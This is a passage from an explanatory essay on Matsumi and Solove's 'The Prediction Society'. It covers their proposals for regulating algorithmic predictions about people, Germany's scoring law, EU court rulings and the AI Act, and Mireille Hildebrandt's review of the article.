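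Matsumi and Solove argue that predictions about people are often poor, but that they control people's futures whether or not they are accurate. A bank that refuses a loan can stop the applicant from opening her shop, however good or bad its forecast was. Better accuracy would not remove their objection. They write that the predictions in *Minority Report* are more reliable than a criminal trial might be, but that it would still be wrong to punish people for what they haven't done.

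Banks and employers had power over applicants long before they had algorithms, so the argument depends on how much has changed. It has some merit. A borrower whom one loan officer disliked could try another bank, but that helps less if both banks buy the same score. Matsumi and Solove go too far, though, when they write that organisations use predictions "not to see the future but to shape it". A lender whose high rates push borrowers into default usually loses money, and would much rather have predicted correctly. Wisconsin did want to shape the future, but its aim was to prevent the outcomes it predicted.

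In the abstract of their article, Matsumi and Solove ask lawmakers to treat predictions differently from other inferences. Solove has since taken a harder line. In his 2026 essay on TeachPrivacy, he says they both concluded that AI predictions about human behaviour are "irreparably problematic" and that organisations should not use them in most circumstances. This is closer to *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which treats decision-making algorithms of this kind as illegitimate unless someone can show otherwise. Matsumi has not published anything so sweeping under his own name. A rule against most such predictions might well have ended Wisconsin's scores too, although the best evidence on those scores shows no sign that the high-risk label harmed the pupils who narrowly received it.

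## What rules do they propose, and how has the work been received?

Matsumi and Solove think anti-discrimination law isn't enough to protect people from unfair treatment by algorithms. It prohibits worse treatment because of particular traits, such as race, sex or religion, but an algorithm can disadvantage people for almost anything in its data, including their height or what they read. If past borrowers who bought crime novels defaulted more often, a lender's software may give a lower score to an applicant who buys them, and she will usually have no discrimination claim.

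Height is a less clear-cut example than reading habits. Michigan and New York City both ban employers from discriminating by height. Elsewhere in the United States, a height rule can still be unlawful because of whom it excludes. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court rejected Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards, which would have ruled out more than 40% of American women and less than 1% of men. Lawyers call this a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such claims low priority. A disparate impact claim also wouldn't help the reader of crime novels unless most people who read them belong to a protected group.

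Discrimination claims also depend on a comparison between groups. Suppose the bus company's software is equally unreliable for men and women, and for drivers of every race. The company may have taken drivers off the road for no good reason, but none of them can claim discrimination.

### Which predictions should the law cover?

Matsumi and Solove reject a law that covers every prediction because it would be too broad. Such a law would impose the same duties on a streaming service predicting what a subscriber will watch as on a court predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

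They also reject a law limited to fully automated decisions as too narrow. Article 22 of the GDPR has roughly this limit, giving people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can try to avoid the article by having an employee approve each result, but an employee who can't see how the software reached a score has little basis for overruling it. A judge made the final decision in *Loomis*, but that didn't help Loomis refute his rating.

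They therefore want the rules to vary with context. In her review for Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt notes that they also ask for specific requirements on training data. These proposals are still some way from a draft statute. In the abstract of *The Prediction Society*, they promise only to "examine the issues laws must consider", and a legislature would have to decide where the duties should begin, between the example of the film and that of the prison sentence.

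### Testing, fairness and bans

One of their proposals is what they call a scientific approach, which would require organisations to test a predictive system before using it for consequential decisions. The companies that make and use the system would bear the burden of proof, and regulators with the right expertise would review the evidence. At present, a rejected loan applicant has to show that something is wrong with a model she has never seen. Under this proposal, the lender would instead have to prove that its model works before using it.

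Testing would probably be most useful against crude or badly built models. It seems harder to apply to the bus driver, because the only convincing test is a trial in which some flagged drivers keep driving. A regulator would have to demand such trials or accept weaker evidence. Results also go out of date, as Wisconsin's training data did, so models would need to be tested again after launch.

A system can pass every test and still be unfair, so Matsumi and Solove add a humanities approach, judging whether a particular use of a prediction is fair and just. A dropout score could be acceptable when a school uses it to assign tutors but not when a college uses it to reject applicants. This standard is much vaguer than a statistical test, and two regulators could easily disagree about how to apply it. In some cases, Matsumi and Solove would ban a prediction outright, even a highly accurate one.

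American law already has a ban of this kind. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using genetic test results to refuse cover or set premiums, and stops most employers from using them in hiring. Some of these tests predict far more accurately than any credit score. A person with the full form of the mutation for Huntington's disease will almost certainly develop it if she lives long enough. Congress banned health insurers from using this information because it thought the use unfair, however accurate the tests were. The ban also depends on context, since it doesn't cover life insurance.

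### Expiry dates and ways out

Two of the proposals follow more directly from Matsumi's earlier work on time. The first is an expiry date for predictions. American law already does something similar for facts by requiring credit reporting agencies to drop most negative entries after seven years. An expiry date would help most when a prediction might never be proved right or wrong. For example, a company that predicts a woman will get divorced one day would have to stop using the prediction after, say, two years.

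An expiry date on predictions would achieve little unless new predictions had to use newer data, because a company could otherwise rerun its model the next morning and get the same answer. It could also conflict with testing if it required organisations to delete old predictions. Researchers could measure the bias in Wisconsin's scores only because years of them were still available. A legislature could avoid this problem by letting organisations keep expired predictions for audits but banning their use in decisions.

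The second proposal would give people a way to escape the consequences of a prediction that nobody can verify. Unlike the right to rectification, it would not require them to show that the prediction is wrong. For example, a lender might offer a small trial loan to applicants it would otherwise refuse.

Someone has to pay for an escape route. The bank that refused 1,000 applicants would have been repaid by about 200 of them. If it lends $500 to each of the 1,000 and the same share defaults, it will find the 200 good borrowers but could lose up to $400,000 on the other 800, or $2,000 for each good borrower it finds. It might recover the money from later loans to those borrowers or raise its rates for everyone. An escape route could still be worth the cost, especially where a wrong prediction keeps someone in prison, but it is harder to justify for small commercial decisions.

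Matsumi and Solove also accept that remedies for individuals can't solve society-wide problems. If every employer buys the same score, freeing one applicant from its effects doesn't help the others.

### Germany's rule on scoring

Their model provision is section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, on scoring. It defines scoring as the use of a probability value for a person's specific future conduct when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. A business may do this only if it meets four conditions:

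- It complies with data protection law.
- The data are demonstrably essential for calculating the probability, and the method is a scientifically recognised mathematical and statistical one.
- The calculation doesn't rely on address data alone.
- If the calculation does use address data, the business has told the person beforehand and kept a record of having done so.

The definition depends on future conduct, so it separates predictions from other inferences, as Matsumi had wanted since 2018. It also applies whether or not an employee makes the final decision. The second condition is a short version of the scientific approach.

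But the section leaves out most of what they propose. It has no expiry date, no opt-out for the person scored, and no review by a regulator before a business uses a score. It also covers only contracts, so it would not have applied to a criminal sentence or a dropout warning. A lender could meet all four conditions and still wrongly refuse the 200 applicants who would have repaid.

The section's legal position became less secure after they posted their draft. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, and a woman whose loan application a bank had refused. SCHUFA had given her the score and a general description of its method, but treated the details as a trade secret. The court held that an agency that produces a score is itself making an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. This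 partly answers the complaint that Article 22 is too narrow, since it can now apply to the agency even when a clerk at the bank is involved in the decision.

The ruling also meant that German law could authorise such scores only if it met the GDPR's conditions, including safeguards for the person scored. The German court that had referred the case seriously doubted that section 31 was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question for it to decide.

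In February 2024, the German government proposed a bill to replace section 31 with a new section 37a and ban scores based on, among other things, people's names, home addresses, social media data or the payments in and out of their bank accounts. The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early in 2025, so section 31 remained in force after the ruling, with its compatibility with EU law still in doubt.

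EU law has since given borrowers more help. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to score them. A new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for human review when the assessment of their creditworthiness is partly or fully automated. Borrowers still can't prove that they will repay, but they can at least find out what the lender relied on and dispute it with a person.

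### Hildebrandt's review

The most detailed published response to the article is Hildebrandt's review of the draft. She co-directed the group where Matsumi was writing his doctorate, according to LSTS's notice of the review, *Prof Mireille Hildebrandt reviews The Prediction Society*, and the authors thank her in the published article for her comments. The review journal's full name is The Journal of Things We Like (Lots), so its readers expect praise. Her criticisms are more informative given that expectation and her ties to the authors.

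Hildebrandt praises the paper's "lucid narrative argumentation" and thinks it could start a new conversation in the United States about constitutional rights beyond privacy. She particularly likes that it doesn't reduce everything to harm. A lawyer who thinks only about harm has to find an injured person and estimate the injury. Hildebrandt argues that this approach misses how predictions change what people are able to do, and that it can't deal with a risk to someone's rights unless that risk can be restated as a risk of harm. Her point is fair in the case of the bus driver, whose lost wages are easy to count but don't reflect the fact that his employer acted on something he hadn't done.

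She is less impressed by the article's originality, writing that "most of the points they make have been made before". On the fossilization problem, she cites her own earlier phrase, "scaling the past while freezing the future". She has an obvious interest in saying the points aren't new, but the basic worry was already old by 2023. She does credit the authors with the argument about time, the part that goes back furthest in Matsumi's own work.

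She also connects the preemptive intervention problem to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. The comparison is rather loose, because Goodhart's law would apply if drivers learned what the software looked for and changed their habits to lower their scores. In the authors' example, the drivers don't change their habits, and the evidence disappears because the company has taken them off the road.

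Hildebrandt's main doubt is about the opening of the draft, where Matsumi and Solove contrast prophecy, based on superstition, with forecasting, based on calculation, and seem to accept that calculation is more accurate. She writes that the distinction has crumbled by the end, "and rightly so". She reads the opening as a rhetorical device for exposing people who sell unreliable predictions as science. Her review's title begins "Addressing the Modern Shamanism", according to COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt reviews Matsumi and Solove’s paper on The Prediction Society*.

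This goes a little too far. The Fragile Families competition showed that many calculated forecasts about people are poor, but researchers could establish that only because the forecasts were specific enough to score, unlike vague prophecies. The authors' own scientific approach also depends on this difference, since testing systems before use would be pointless if calculation were just another superstition.

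Hildebrandt also questions how much organisations can be trusted to restrain themselves. She compares the temptation of algorithms to the Sirens, whom Odysseus could hear safely only because he had himself tied to the mast. In her view, the authors seem to lean towards this kind of self-binding near the end, although elsewhere they argue convincingly for outside powers that can hold organisations in check. She wants legislation that goes beyond privacy and data protection to deal directly with digital services and AI.

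### What the EU's AI Act covers

Hildebrandt called the draft's discussion of one such law, the EU's AI Act, "cursory". She thought this understandable because the act's final text was not yet available, and added that the act contained many of the solutions the authors wanted. The published abstract doesn't mention the act, and it keeps a version of the opening contrast between the predictions people have made "since the earliest days of humankind" and those of machine learning. But an abstract is not a natural place to reply to a reviewer, so it is weak evidence of how far the authors took her criticisms into account.

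As of December 2026, only some of the act's rules on predictions apply. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality, whether someone will commit a crime. It has also banned some forms of social scoring, where an organisation rates people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treats them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did.

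The ban on crime prediction is close to what Matsumi and Solove proposed, because it applies regardless of how accurate the system is. But the word "solely" creates the same kind of gap they found in rules on fully automated decisions. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Sentencing software like that in *Loomis* would probably fall outside the ban if it also used the defendant's criminal record.

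The act addresses most of the article's other examples through duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring, hiring, and pricing life and health insurance. Providers will have to manage risks, check their training data, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for such uses, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

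Even then, the act will not draw Matsumi's general distinction. It lists "predictions" among the outputs of an AI system without limiting the word to the future, so an estimate of whether a patient has a blocked artery today counts as a prediction, as does an estimate of who will default.

### The Canadian citation and later discussion

Matsumi's university reports that the Supreme Court of Canada cited his 2018 solo article, published in a student-edited law review in Alabama, in what the university calls a "landmark digital privacy ruling". The university doesn't name the case or say why the court cited the article. Judges sometimes cite scholarship only to support a definition or a remark about technology, so the citation doesn't show that the court adopted his distinction between vested and unvested matters or that it affected the result.

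Solove has continued to promote the joint article. In a 2026 post on TeachPrivacy, he compares it with the work of Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who writes about privacy. She argues that predictions look like descriptions but are "veiled prescriptive assertions", which tell people how to act. Nothing in the post suggests that Véliz was responding to the article.

Her argument suggests another answer to the question in Matsumi's 2022 conference paper of whether a predictive system asserts a fact or expresses an opinion. On her view, it gives something closer to an instruction than to either. This fits a label such as "high risk" better than a bare score, since Wisconsin advised its schools to start with the pupils with that label.
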